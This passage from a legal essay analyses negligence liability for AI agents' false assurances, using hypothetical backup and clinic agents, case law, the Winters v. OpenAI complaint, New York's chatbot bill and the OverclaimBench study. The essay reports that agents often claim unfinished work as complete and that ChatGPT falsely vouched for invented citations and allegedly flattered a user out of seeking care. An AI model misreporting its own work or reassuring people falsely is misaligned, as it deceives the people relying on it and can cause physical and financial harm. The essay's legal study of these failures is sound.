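The developer of the backup agent is also much less likely than the IT firm to owe the wholesaler a duty of care. It may never have heard of the wholesaler, although § 552 does not require the supplier to know every member of the group by name. If the developer built the agent so that IT firms could forward its reports to their clients, those clients are arguably a limited group. But the wholesaler would have to show that the developer supplied information, rather than software that later produced some, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce doubts that a court would regard a developer as the speaker. The wholesaler also chose to contract with the IT firm, and the IT firm with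 the developer, so a court will hesitate to find that the developer took on a separate responsibility to a business it had no contract with.

The developer's advertising could change this. Wong argues that the scope of a provider's duty depends heavily on what the provider claims the system can do. A company that markets an "intelligent assistant" may be inviting customers to expect what they would get from a human secretary. Wong thinks the provider's contract terms and warnings should not settle the matter alone, and that a chatbot should not enlarge its provider's duty simply by claiming expertise. On that approach, the developer might be responsible to the wholesaler if its website promised that business owners could rely on the nightly confirmation, but not merely because a report contained the word "verified".

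Bristows' *Can AI be sued* reports that the taskforce, in its draft, expected negligence claims for economic loss caused by AI to generally involve either professional negligence or statements made by AI. The wholesaler's best chance in negligence is therefore a claim based on the statement, and the obvious defendant is the company that sent it.

### Whether "action taken" includes doing nothing

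When a false statement leads to physical harm, whether to a person or to property, American courts can turn to § 311 of the same Restatement. Under that section, a person who carelessly gives false information is liable, even if unpaid, for physical harm resulting from "action taken" by someone who reasonably relied on it. The victim can be the person who received the information or a third person whom the speaker should have expected the action to endanger.

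*King v. Auto Max Corporation*, a 2024 decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, shows how much easier § 311 is to satisfy than § 552. Auto Max, a car dealer, hired Vernon King to transport a pickup truck. An online service generated a dispatch sheet that listed the truck as "operable", although the dealer's purchase receipt mentioned a mechanical problem. King assumed that the transmission would hold the truck while he unloaded it, but the drive shaft was missing and the truck rolled over his leg. Auto Max argued that it had no duty to give King specific information about the truck. The judge called this a strawman. The dealer could have said nothing, but once it described the truck, it had to take care. He left a jury to decide whether it had. He also noted that § 311, unlike § 552, does not require the speaker to have intended the other person to rely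 on the statement.

King took action by trying to drive the truck off the carrier. A false assurance typically leads people not to act, and a defendant could argue that § 311 does not cover harm from inaction. The Restatement's section on fraud, § 525, refers to inducing someone "to act or to refrain from action", so the drafters knew how to mention inaction when they wanted to. On this reading, someone who drives onto a bridge after hearing it is safe can sue, but someone who stays in a burning building after hearing the fire is out cannot.

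The best answer to this argument is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Garcia v. Superior Court (State of California)* (1990). Grace Morales had left Napoleon Johnson, who was on parole for murdering his wife. Johnson told his parole officer, Michael Ybarra, that he was looking for Morales and would kill her if he found her. According to her children's complaint, Morales later told Ybarra by phone that she feared Johnson, and Ybarra replied, "He's not going to come looking for you." Johnson kidnapped and killed her. The children claimed that she "failed to take steps to protect herself" because Ybarra had reassured her and medical staff had not warned her.

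The lower court had rejected the claim because Ybarra had no special relationship with Morales or Johnson that would oblige him to protect someone else. The Supreme Court of California said this was the wrong test because it applies to defendants who did nothing, and the family complained that Ybarra's words had made Morales less careful. Ybarra had no duty to volunteer information, but that "does not entitle one to speak falsely". A member of the public could reasonably think that a parole officer had special knowledge of a parolee, so once Ybarra chose to discuss the danger, he had to do so with care.

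The family still had to plead that Ybarra owed Morales this duty, that he gave her false information at least negligently, that she actually and reasonably relied on it, and that her reliance led to her death. The complaint failed on reliance because it described Morales as frightened of Johnson, and the court would not assume that she had believed Ybarra. The court allowed the family to amend the complaint, so the ruling did not decide what Ybarra had said or whether the state had to pay.

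The court quoted the words "action taken" and then applied § 311 to a woman who allegedly failed to act, without addressing the difference. The decision is good authority for including inaction, though a reasoned answer would have been better, and courts in other states may disagree. A literal reading would also make the result depend on whether the reliance happens to be describable as an action. The wholesaler cancelled its weekly copy, which is an action. If it had forgotten to make the copy because the message reassured it, the speaker's fault and the loss would have been the same.

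Three justices dissented, and Justice Mosk argued that false statements leading to physical injury belong under the ordinary rules of negligence. He would have treated the reasonableness of Morales's conduct as a matter of comparative fault, which reduces a careless claimant's damages, rather than as something her children had to plead. Chief Justice Lucas replied in a separate opinion that the person who hears a statement often has the last chance to avoid the danger and may be the best judge of it. That reasoning applies only if the victim heard the statement. The patient in the clinic case did not, and would do much better under Mosk's approach.

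Mosk also discussed *Connelly v. State of California* (1970), in which a marina owner called the state's water department during heavy rains and received inaccurate forecasts of the river's height. He set his docks too low, and the flood damaged them. Although he was running a business, his claim could proceed in ordinary negligence because the damage was to physical property. The wholesaler could use the same reasoning if a court accepted that lost data is damaged property.

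### Ambulances, waiting rooms and black ice

English judges do not have to interpret the words "action taken", and they have dealt with inaction more directly. In *Kent v. Griffiths & Ors* (2000), a Court of Appeal case, a doctor attending a woman with an asthma attack rang the London Ambulance Service at 4.25 pm and asked it to send an ambulance immediately. The service replied "okay doctor". When the woman's husband rang at 4.38, the service told him that the crew was well on its way and needed another seven or eight minutes. At 4.54 it told the doctor to expect the ambulance in a couple of minutes. The ambulance arrived at 5.05, having taken 34 minutes to travel 6.5 miles. The trial judge found that a crew member had falsified the record to show an arrival at 4.47.

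The woman suffered a respiratory arrest that a prompt ambulance would very probably have prevented. The doctor testified that if she had known at the start about the 40-minute wait, she would probably have asked the husband to drive his wife to hospital. The trial judge awarded £362,377.

The ambulance service argued on appeal that, like a fire brigade, it owed no duty in English law to answer a call for help. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that an ambulance service provides health care and that this one came under a duty to the patient when it accepted the call. The service's lawyers had also compared it to a volunteer rescuer, who is liable only for making things worse. The judgment records the reply that the service had done so, because without its promise the woman would have travelled by car. A later Supreme Court judgment describes the call handler's misleading assurances as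 an alternative basis for the decision.

That later judgment is the UK Supreme Court's *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018). Michael Darnley went to an emergency department after an attacker hit him on the head. The receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours. In fact, a triage nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes, and the hospital's receptionists testified that they usually told patients with head injuries to expect roughly that. Darnley left after 19 minutes without telling anyone, collapsed at his mother's house and suffered permanent brain damage. If he had collapsed at the hospital, surgeons would have operated sooner and he would have made a nearly full recovery.

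Two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal found no duty. They regarded waiting times as information that receptionists gave out of courtesy, and feared that liability would lead hospitals to tell their staff to say nothing. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that a hospital owes a patient it has booked in a duty to avoid causing physical injury, which includes taking reasonable care not to give misleading information that may foreseeably cause such injury. Because this duty was already established, the court saw no need to ask again whether imposing it was fair. The pressure on a busy receptionist is relevant to whether she was careless, not to whether the hospital owed a duty.

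The court also refused to distinguish between doctors and receptionists, because the duty was the hospital's and the hospital had made receptionists the first point of contact. If a hospital gave that job to an AI agent, the same reasoning would apply to the agent's misleading answers. The fear that liability would discourage people from giving information also applies to AI agents, because a deployer could reduce its exposure by switching off status reports. The UK Supreme Court thought this fear was exaggerated for hospitals, but it may be more realistic for a software company, which can change one setting for all its customers.

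In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police and another* (2024), the UK Supreme Court explained why reassurance can create a duty even towards someone who never hears it. A driver who had skidded on black ice was warning other motorists to slow down, but stopped doing so when the police arrived. The police put up a "slow" sign, cleared the debris, and left, taking the sign with them. Shortly afterwards, another car skidded on the ice and hit a motorist's car, killing him.

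His widow argued that the police had made matters worse by causing the first driver to stop giving warnings. The court accepted that if a defendant knows or ought to know that someone needs help, and that it has discouraged another person from giving that help, it must take reasonable steps to provide the help itself. To decide whether the defendant made matters worse, a court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never become involved. But the claim failed because nothing showed that the police knew or should have known about the driver's warnings.

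It would be easier to prove that a company knew people would rely on its agent's assurances if it supplied the agent to take over a safety task. Customers buy such an agent so that their staff can stop doing the work, and the supplier can expect those staff not to step in when the agent reports that the work is finished.

### Taking on a protective task

American law has a similar idea in §§ 323 and 324A of the Restatement, which concern undertakings. Under § 323, someone who undertakes to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's things must perform it with reasonable care. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the risk, or if the harm occurs because the other person relied on the undertaking. Neither condition mentions "action taken", so § 323 readily covers a claimant who did nothing because someone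 else had promised to do the job.

Section 324A extends this to third parties. If a company undertakes a service for a customer and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect others, it can be liable to those others if its carelessness increased their risk, if it took over a duty that the customer owed them, or if they were harmed because they or the customer relied on the company. The victim therefore need not have heard of the company. Injured workers have used this section against insurers that inspected their workplaces, with mixed results, since courts often find that the insurer inspected for its own benefit.

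An undertaking is a commitment to do something, and a false report alone may not amount to one. An agent that reports once that a valve is closed has given information, which § 311 covers. If the supplier runs an agent that monitors the valve every hour, the supplier has arguably undertaken the monitoring. The false report then matters mainly because it explains why nobody else monitored the valve.

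The House of Lords refused to go this far in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995). A cargo ship, the *Nicholas H*, developed cracks in its hull during a voyage. A surveyor from a classification society, which inspects ships and certifies their condition, first called for permanent repairs, but after the shipowners objected, he allowed the ship to continue with temporary ones. It sank within days, with cargo worth about $6.2 million. The cargo owners recovered only $500,000 from the shipowners, whose liability was limited, and sued the society for the rest.

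The judges held by four to one that the society owed the cargo owners no duty, even assuming the surveyor had been careless. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and a claim against the society would have upset that division. It would also have added another layer of insurance and perhaps made societies more cautious about taking on ships that needed inspection. The cargo owners had not dealt with the society or relied on the surveyor's decision. Lord Lloyd, who dissented, thought this was a straightforward case of physical damage.

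*Marc Rich* is the developer's best precedent in the backup case, because the IT firm's contract may cap its liability to the wholesaler, and a claim against the developer would bypass that cap. The precedent is much weaker against an injured person who never agreed to any division of risk. Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger hurt in a crash. The court distinguished *Marc Rich* partly because the passenger had suffered personal injury.

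### The clinic and the developer of its agent

The parole officer, call handler, receptionist and surveyor in the older cases were all human. Wong describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as apparently the only authority directly on a duty of care for a chatbot's negligent misstatements, and notes that the tribunal cited no authority for the duty it found. Applying the older cases to an agent's status report is therefore an inference, but a fairly strong one, since most of them base the duty on the organisation's position. The ruling in *Garcia* depended on Ybarra's apparent special knowledge, and an agent reporting on its own work can seem to have even more, because the reader may have no other account of what happened.

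The clinic's duty to the patient whom the agent missed is easy to establish, because a clinic that orders a test already owes the patient reasonable care in dealing with the result. The patient does not need *Darnley* or § 311, because the claim is that the clinic failed to pass on an abnormal result, and the agent's report to the staff only explains why that happened. Those authorities would matter if the agent had written to the patient that the results were normal, because the clinic would then also owe a duty to take care over that message.

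Suing the developer is harder, and the outcome depends largely on what it sold. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The tool's developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would have difficulty detecting. An agent built to notify patients of abnormal results fits this description well. Its developer knows that a missed patient may go untreated, and that staff who read "every patient contacted" have no obvious reason to check whether anyone was missed.

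*Tindall* would give an English patient a further argument, because the developer designed the agent to replace calls that the clinic's staff would otherwise have made to patients themselves. An American patient could make a similar argument under § 324A, since the clinic relied on the agent and the agent was performing a task that the clinic owed its patients. The developer would answer that it had sold software and had not undertaken to contact anyone. That answer is more convincing if the clinic installed and configured the program than if the developer runs the service every day, chooses the model behind it and monitors its performance.

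The taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to address risks of harm. A&O Shearman found this surprising, because it seems to penalise developers for fixing their products, but noted some support for the taskforce's view in *Tulip Trading*, a 2023 Court of Appeal ruling. The court thought it arguable that developers who controlled and updated cryptocurrency software owed duties to the currency's owners. The firm doubts that developers will respond by withholding updates, because leaving a known fault unfixed makes an injury more likely and would look careless if a court found a duty anyway.

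### Companies that make general-purpose models

The company that trained the underlying model is one step further removed from the person harmed. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the taskforce's view that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Makers of general-purpose models are, in most circumstances, less likely to be liable for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. These models have so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that any particular one was foreseeable.

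Developers and deployers can still be liable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes another passage, where the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The two passages are consistent, but they suggest opposite answers for status reports, depending on exactly what the company had to foresee.

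Whether the model's developer owed the patient a duty of care depends partly on how specifically it had to foresee the harm. It has a good defence if it had to foresee that a clinic would use its model to notify patients and that the model would miss one, particularly if another company built the agent and did little testing. It has almost no defence if it only had to foresee that a model sold for delegated work would sometimes report unfinished work as complete. Yang and colleagues have shown how common such reports are among coding agents, so a company that sells models for use in agents will find it hard to claim it didn't know about the problem. Courts normally require a defendant to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, which favours the patient. But they are also reluctant to recognise duties to an indeterminate class, which favours the company, because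 a general-purpose model's users and the people they deal with could include almost anyone.

A court could reconcile these concerns by looking at what the model company did beyond releasing the model. The claim would be weak against a company that only offers access to a text generator. A company that sells a ready-made agent for health clinics, or helps a customer build one, knows whose safety depends on the agent's reports and is effectively an application developer. Even that knowledge may not be enough to establish a duty of care for purely financial loss. The wholesaler would still need to show that the model company had taken on responsibility to it, and a company that supplied a model to the developer of a backup agent has probably never promised the wholesaler anything.

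## Applying professional standards to assurances

If the clinic owed its patient a duty of care, a court must still decide how careful the clinic had to be when its agent reported that it had contacted everyone. The standard of a competent fellow professional clearly applies to a professional who relies on an agent's report. It is much less clear whether that standard can apply to a company whose software merely sounds like a professional, though several claimants in California are now arguing that it can.

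### How much a professional has to check

English courts take the standard from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about using relaxants, which carried risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, and the jury found for the hospital. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a judge may reject a professional practice that does not withstand logical analysis.

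American courts also rely heavily on what the profession does, which they usually learn from expert witnesses, but they occasionally require more than the profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's highest court found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient a cheap, harmless test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people under 40. Few courts have followed that decision.

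These rules are awkward to apply to AI agents because most professions have not settled how much of an agent's report to check. If every clinic in the area trusted the same agent, the clinic could call an expert to testify to that. This would be a fair defence if checking were slow and rarely found anything. But a receptionist would need only a few minutes to compare the laboratory's list of abnormal results with the agent's record of sent messages, and a judge applying *Bolitho* might well find it illogical for a whole profession to skip that check.

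*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is the best-known case of a professional penalised for skipping an easy check. Roberto Mata sued the airline over an injury, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find cases supporting a reply, but several of them did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of them. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were genuine, and it answered that they "can be found in reputable legal databases". This was a false assurance about the system's own work, and Schwartz could have tested it by searching the databases.

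Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. He also made them write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

*Mata* is weaker authority on negligence than its fame suggests. The judge enforced the lawyers' duty to the court and found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the invented cases after the airline and the court had questioned them. Mata himself received nothing, and he would have struggled to win a negligence claim over the invented cases. The judge dismissed his lawsuit because it was filed too late, and real citations would probably not have saved it.

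Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists failures that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks could make a professional liable for negligence, including choosing an AI system without adequate due diligence, not testing whether it suits the task, not understanding its limitations and not maintaining appropriate human oversight. The clinic could therefore be negligent if it bought an agent that it had never tried on patients with out-of-date contact details. It could also be negligent if it bought a suitable agent but never checked its reports, since a later update may change how the agent behaves.

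The taskforce also thinks a professional can be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have. Mills & Reeve give its example of a radiologist who does not use a highly effective and reasonably priced system for spotting tumours. Other examples are an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud across a very large number of similar transactions, and a solicitor who never advises a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a mass of documents.

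The clinic may not always be able to protect itself by having staff telephone patients instead of using an agent. Staff miss patients too, and if agents come to miss fewer, a clinic that refuses to use one may have to explain why. There is also a limit to how much checking a court can sensibly demand, because an agent would save no work if staff had to ring every patient to confirm that it had written to them. A competent clinic would focus its checks on the mistakes that agents are known to make, and one of the most common is falsely claiming to have finished the job.

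### Why the clinic cannot blame its supplier

Suppose the clinic did all of this and the agent still missed a patient, because its developer had carelessly introduced a fault in an update the night before. Under ordinary negligence law, the clinic could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that the patient should sue the developer. That defense fails if the clinic owes a non-delegable duty, because the clinic remains responsible for work it hands to others.

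The leading English case on non-delegable duties is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. Lord Sumption, in the UK Supreme Court, set out when such a duty arises. The claimant must be especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant, must already be in the defendant's care, and must have no control over how the defendant does its job. The defendant must have delegated part of the task it had taken on, and the contractor must have been negligent in performing that part.

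The clinic's patient fits most of this description. The clinic might reply that the patient was at home and not on a ward, citing *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), where the Court of Appeal held that a hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's careless handling of a tissue sample. The court distinguished testing a sample from treating an admitted patient. But the woman in *Farraj* was not the hospital's patient, since a doctor in Jordan had sent the sample. The clinic ordered the test for its own patient and took on reporting the result.

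Lord Sumption's last condition is a problem for the patient if neither the clinic nor the developer was careless. Holding the clinic liable would then come close to strict liability, and *Woodland* does not go that far. The taskforce's example of an NHS trust with a defective diagnostic tool does not settle the point, because it assumes that the developer was at fault. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce's consultation draft did not discuss non-delegable duties, so the people it consulted never saw this part of the analysis.

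A clinic that pays the patient can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but it would have to prove that the developer was also liable to the patient for the same damage. The uncertainty about the developer's duty of care therefore affects the clinic's claim but does not delay the patient's compensation.

### Winters v. OpenAI

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home has no clinic to sue. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. No court has yet tested his account, which appears in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

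Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o. He alleges that it at first advised him to see a healthcare provider about his symptoms, but did so less often as the conversations grew longer and more personal. In June 2025 he had several dizzy spells, one of which forced him to leave a church service. An emergency crew examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It told him that he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend".

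According to Winters, ChatGPT encouraged him to stay in his recliner and suggested his condition would not count as serious until he had eight to ten more episodes. When he mentioned people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it praised him for choosing a "physiologically sound path to recovery". Hours before his collapse, he asked about tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT called "very likely another minor piece of the long story" and "not something dangerous".

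On the morning of 13 July 2025, Winters called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath, and the hospital found massive blood clots in both lungs. He alleges that his doctors attributed the clots to his lack of movement and thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. On his account, the advice to keep still may have helped cause the clots, and the reassurance may have delayed their treatment. Only the delay is harmful inaction, because he was following a treatment plan when he kept still.

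Winters brings eight claims. Four allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed or lacked adequate warnings, and he pleads each fault as both strict liability and negligence. A fifth treats a breach of California's licensing laws as negligence. Two more allege unfair competition and invasion of privacy. The remaining claim is against Altman personally and alleges that he took charge of safety testing before GPT-4o's release and then rushed it. The complaint also relies on statutes about claims that outlive the victim, although Winters is alive. That drafting looks borrowed from cases about deaths, and his lawyers can correct it.

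The plaintiff does not plead medical malpractice or negligent misrepresentation, although his lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. A misrepresentation claim would have made his own judgment central to the case. OpenAI could have asked why he believed a chatbot over his congregation or did not listen to his wife, a registered nurse.

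OpenAI has so far responded in the press. According to Quartz, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. He pointed to the company's terms of service and said that newer models were better at recognising when a user should seek help. The Next Web reported a further comment that treating chatbots as the full explanation for people's medical decisions is an oversimplification. News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026.

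Winters relied on a chatbot's opinion about his body, whereas the clinic's staff relied on an agent's account of its own work. In both cases, people received a confident reassurance and then saw no reason to act. A court would need medical evidence to decide whether the chatbot's opinion was careless, but it could read a log to find out whether the agent contacted every patient. OpenAI's defence is also harder to apply to the clinic's agent. People have reason to distrust ChatGPT's diagnosis because it is not a doctor, but that has no bearing on whether an agent sent the messages it reported sending.

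### Claims about practising without a licence

In his fifth claim, Winters comes closest to relying on a professional standard. California's Business and Professions Code prohibits practising medicine without a certificate. Under the state's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute and so caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone the statute was meant to protect. OpenAI could rebut the presumption by proving it had acted with due care. If it could not, Winters would establish carelessness without having to prove what a competent doctor or AI company would have done.

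The court would first have to accept that a company practises medicine when its software answers a question about symptoms. Winters also relies on a newer section of the code, which prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed human is providing the care, but that section took effect in January 2026, almost six months after his embolism. He relies mostly on ChatGPT's authoritative tone and its use of his medical history, which may not be enough to imply that a human doctor was writing.

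In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor with no licence to practise medicine had treated a woman who then became paralysed. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not itself evidence of negligence, because it had not caused the injury, and that she had to prove the treatment was unskilful. But the court also held that a person who offers treatment must meet the standard of those who offer it lawfully. New York's legislature later made unlicensed practice of medicine evidence of negligence. The court's remark about offering treatment may be more useful to claimants like Winters, since it bases the standard on the job a defendant offers to do.

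Other claimants are making similar arguments. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, in which a family alleges that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by recommending drug doses. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a later suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

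The insurer Nippon Life has made the argument about law instead of medicine. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports Nippon Life's allegation that ChatGPT helped a woman named Dela Torre attack a settlement she had reached with the insurer. She then filed 21 motions, along with other papers, and later brought a new lawsuit. According to National Law Review, Nippon Life also alleges that ChatGPT told her that her lawyer's correct advice was an attempt to gaslight her.

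Nippon Life never believed anything ChatGPT wrote, so its position resembles that of the clinic's patient, who was harmed because someone else believed an AI's assurance. A claim based on a licensing law could help such third parties because they would not have to show that they relied on the AI themselves. But these laws mainly protect the people who receive advice, and Nippon Life was the recipient's opponent in the dispute.

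### New York's chatbot bill

New York's Senate Bill S7263 would have turned this theory into a statute. The original text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025), prohibited the owner or deployer of a chatbot from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The bill covered medicine, nursing, pharmacy, engineering and law, among other professions. Anyone harmed could sue for their actual losses, and the business could not avoid liability by telling users they were talking to a machine.

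Lawyers disagreed about the bill. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), a committee supported it but worried that covering so many professions at once would create uncertainty and discourage legitimate uses of AI. The committee recommended starting with the professions where the public is most at risk. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the bill reached far beyond impersonation and left courts to guess where information ended and professional practice began.

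The sponsors changed the bill substantially in May 2026. The New York State Senate's amended text prohibits an operator from "knowingly" permitting a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a human. It makes an exception when users deliberately get around the safeguards. Injured people can no longer sue under the bill, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The title still refers to liability for damages.

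The bill is not law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and lists no later action. If the legislature does not pass it by the end of the year, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. New York did enact a different chatbot law in October 2026, which restricts how companion chatbots may behave with children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

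Even if it passed, the amended bill would do little about false status reports. Running backups is not a licensed profession, and an agent that notifies patients might not count as a chatbot. Nor would the agent be impersonating a doctor merely by claiming to have sent letters. Both versions of the bill also exclude a developer that licenses its chatbot to another business, so the clinic would be responsible for a chatbot it had licensed, rather than the developer.

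### Whether AI companies should meet a professional standard

Supporters of a professional standard can point out that people trust a system that writes like a doctor, and that the companies know this. Hansen, in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, cites a survey by The Mesothelioma Center in which 52% of Americans had used AI to check symptoms. A third of those said they would skip or delay care if the AI told them it was unnecessary. These are only predictions, but they make it hard for a company to call such a delay unforeseeable. Tech Justice Law also cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies in a set of test cases, though newer models may do better.

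American courts have disagreed about whether people who supply software are professionals. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey refused to create a new wrong called "computer malpractice", reasoning that technical complexity does not by itself justify greater liability. But in *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), an Indiana appeals court compared a business that commissions custom software with a patient seeking treatment, and expected the programmers to have the ordinary skill of their trade. Under that approach, the makers of a medical chatbot would have to be competent software developers, but not competent doctors.

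A 1938 English case, *Philips v William Whiteley*, suggests that doctors may be the wrong comparison. A jeweller pierced a woman's ears and she developed an abscess. The judge held him to the standard of a competent jeweller, not a surgeon, because anyone who wanted a surgeon's standard should have gone to a surgeon. OpenAI could make the same argument about ChatGPT, but it is weaker for a company that advertises a health service and invites people to upload their medical records, as OpenAI now does.

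*Bolam* also presupposes a body of practitioners whose practices a court can examine, and no such body exists for chatbots. It is also unclear what a doctor would do in a chatbot's position. A doctor who learned of a patient's groin pain by text message would probably want to examine the patient, so a chatbot held to that standard might have to answer most questions about symptoms by recommending an appointment.

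Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* warned that the original S7263 could lead companies to filter or abandon health and legal information. A professional standard backed by damages would create the same pressure, which would be bad for people who cannot get professional help. Winters turned to the internet after what he describes as years of doctors dismissing his symptoms, and Hansen thinks the cost of American healthcare is driving others to chatbots. Courts would tend to underestimate the harm of losing this information, because the people whom a chatbot correctly sends to hospital don't bring lawsuits.

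These are good reasons not to treat every chatbot as a physician, but courts can set a standard for a job that requires no licence. In *Darnley*, the UK Supreme Court judged the hospital by what a reasonably competent and well-informed emergency receptionist would have told the patient. England's NHS 111 telephone service is closer to a chatbot. Its call handlers are mostly not clinicians, and they follow scripted questions to decide who needs urgent care. A court could ask whether a chatbot was as careful as a competent service of that kind. On Winters's account, weeks of immobility followed by groin pain should probably have prompted a question about blood clots. This standard would apply only when a company's system told somebody that a symptom could wait, so companies would remain free to explain what dysautonomia is.

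The standard for a status report can also depend on the work involved rather than on whether the agent holds a licence. Keeping track of which patients have received their results is clerical work, and a competent clerk would not write "every patient contacted" without checking the names against the list. The clinic's patient would not need a medical expert to establish that standard. If the agent had reported "all results reviewed, none urgent", it would have been doing a clinician's job, and the patient would have a much stronger argument for judging the report by a clinician's standard.

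## Judging whether the developer or deployer was careless

To win a negligence claim, the wholesaler in the backup case must show that people at the IT firm or the developer took too little care. A false report does not prove this, since even a well-built agent will sometimes produce one.

### From a false sentence to a careless decision

According to Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests that courts focus on the careless acts that allowed a false output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than on the output itself. A court would then ask whether the developer of the backup agent built one that could write "verified" without running a check, and whether it tested how often that happened. For the IT firm, the court would mainly ask whether anyone tried restoring a backup before the agent began messaging customers, or looked at the storage afterwards.

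Enyo Law adds that liability for an agent's autonomous acts will depend on what the system could do, how much autonomy it had, and how closely people supervised it or should have. The firm advises lawyers to think early about preserving audit logs, test records and model cards (documents describing a model's abilities and weaknesses).

The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* had no evidence of this kind and inferred carelessness from the chatbot's wrong answer. An old case, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), offers a justification for this inference. A barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and the court treated the fall itself as evidence of negligence. Barrels rarely fall out of windows when people are careful, and only the warehouse owner could explain what had happened. Air Canada was also the only party that could explain how it had tested its chatbot, and it offered no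 explanation.

The wholesaler would have more trouble with this argument, because it works only for accidents that rarely happen without carelessness. False reports are common even from leading companies' agents, so a single one is weak evidence that a company did anything unusual. But because they are common, it is also harder to excuse a company that knew about the problem and didn't check its agent's reports.

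In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposes that a judge should let a case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safe performance. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to economic loss when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer. Reporting "verified" without having checked looks a lot like lying, so both changes might help the wholesaler. But both are proposals, and a court would have to develop the law to adopt them.

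### What companies can now foresee

A company has to guard against risks it knew or should have known about when it acted. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed in 1947 by a spinal anaesthetic. Disinfectant had apparently seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks, which nobody then knew could happen. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". An IT firm that installed its agent in early 2025 could similarly argue that the risk of false assurances was not yet known, but that argument would be much less convincing if the firm were still running the agent unchecked at the end of 2026.

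By then, researchers had measured the problem directly. In September 2026 Smyth and colleagues released OverclaimBench, which gives agents five review jobs: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a cloud infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. Each model could take in all the files for a job at once, so no agent had to skip any. The researchers planted one to four defects in each job's files and asked the agents to report what their reviews had covered.

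The tests covered eight commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each run in its own company's tools, and four open-weight models run in Anthropic's tools. The scoring was generous, in that a file counted as opened if a single line found only in that file had reached the agent.

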